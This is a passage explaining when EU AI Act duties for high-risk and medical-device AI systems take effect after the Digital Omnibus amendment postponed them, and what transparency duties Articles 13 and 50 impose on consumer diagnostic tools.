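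These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the European Parliament's summary, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices in the second group.

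The earlier date applies to systems for triaging emergency patients, because they are on the Act's stand-alone list. People affected by certain important decisions based on such a system can also ask the organization responsible to explain the system's role. The duties for medical devices could still shrink before 2028, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

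EU law doesn't exempt diagnostic software because its users are patients, but Article 13 of the AI Act is written for organizations that use a system professionally, not for people checking symptoms at home. The Act's clearest duty toward those people is in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The company must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't have to show them why the system suspects a disease such as pneumonia.
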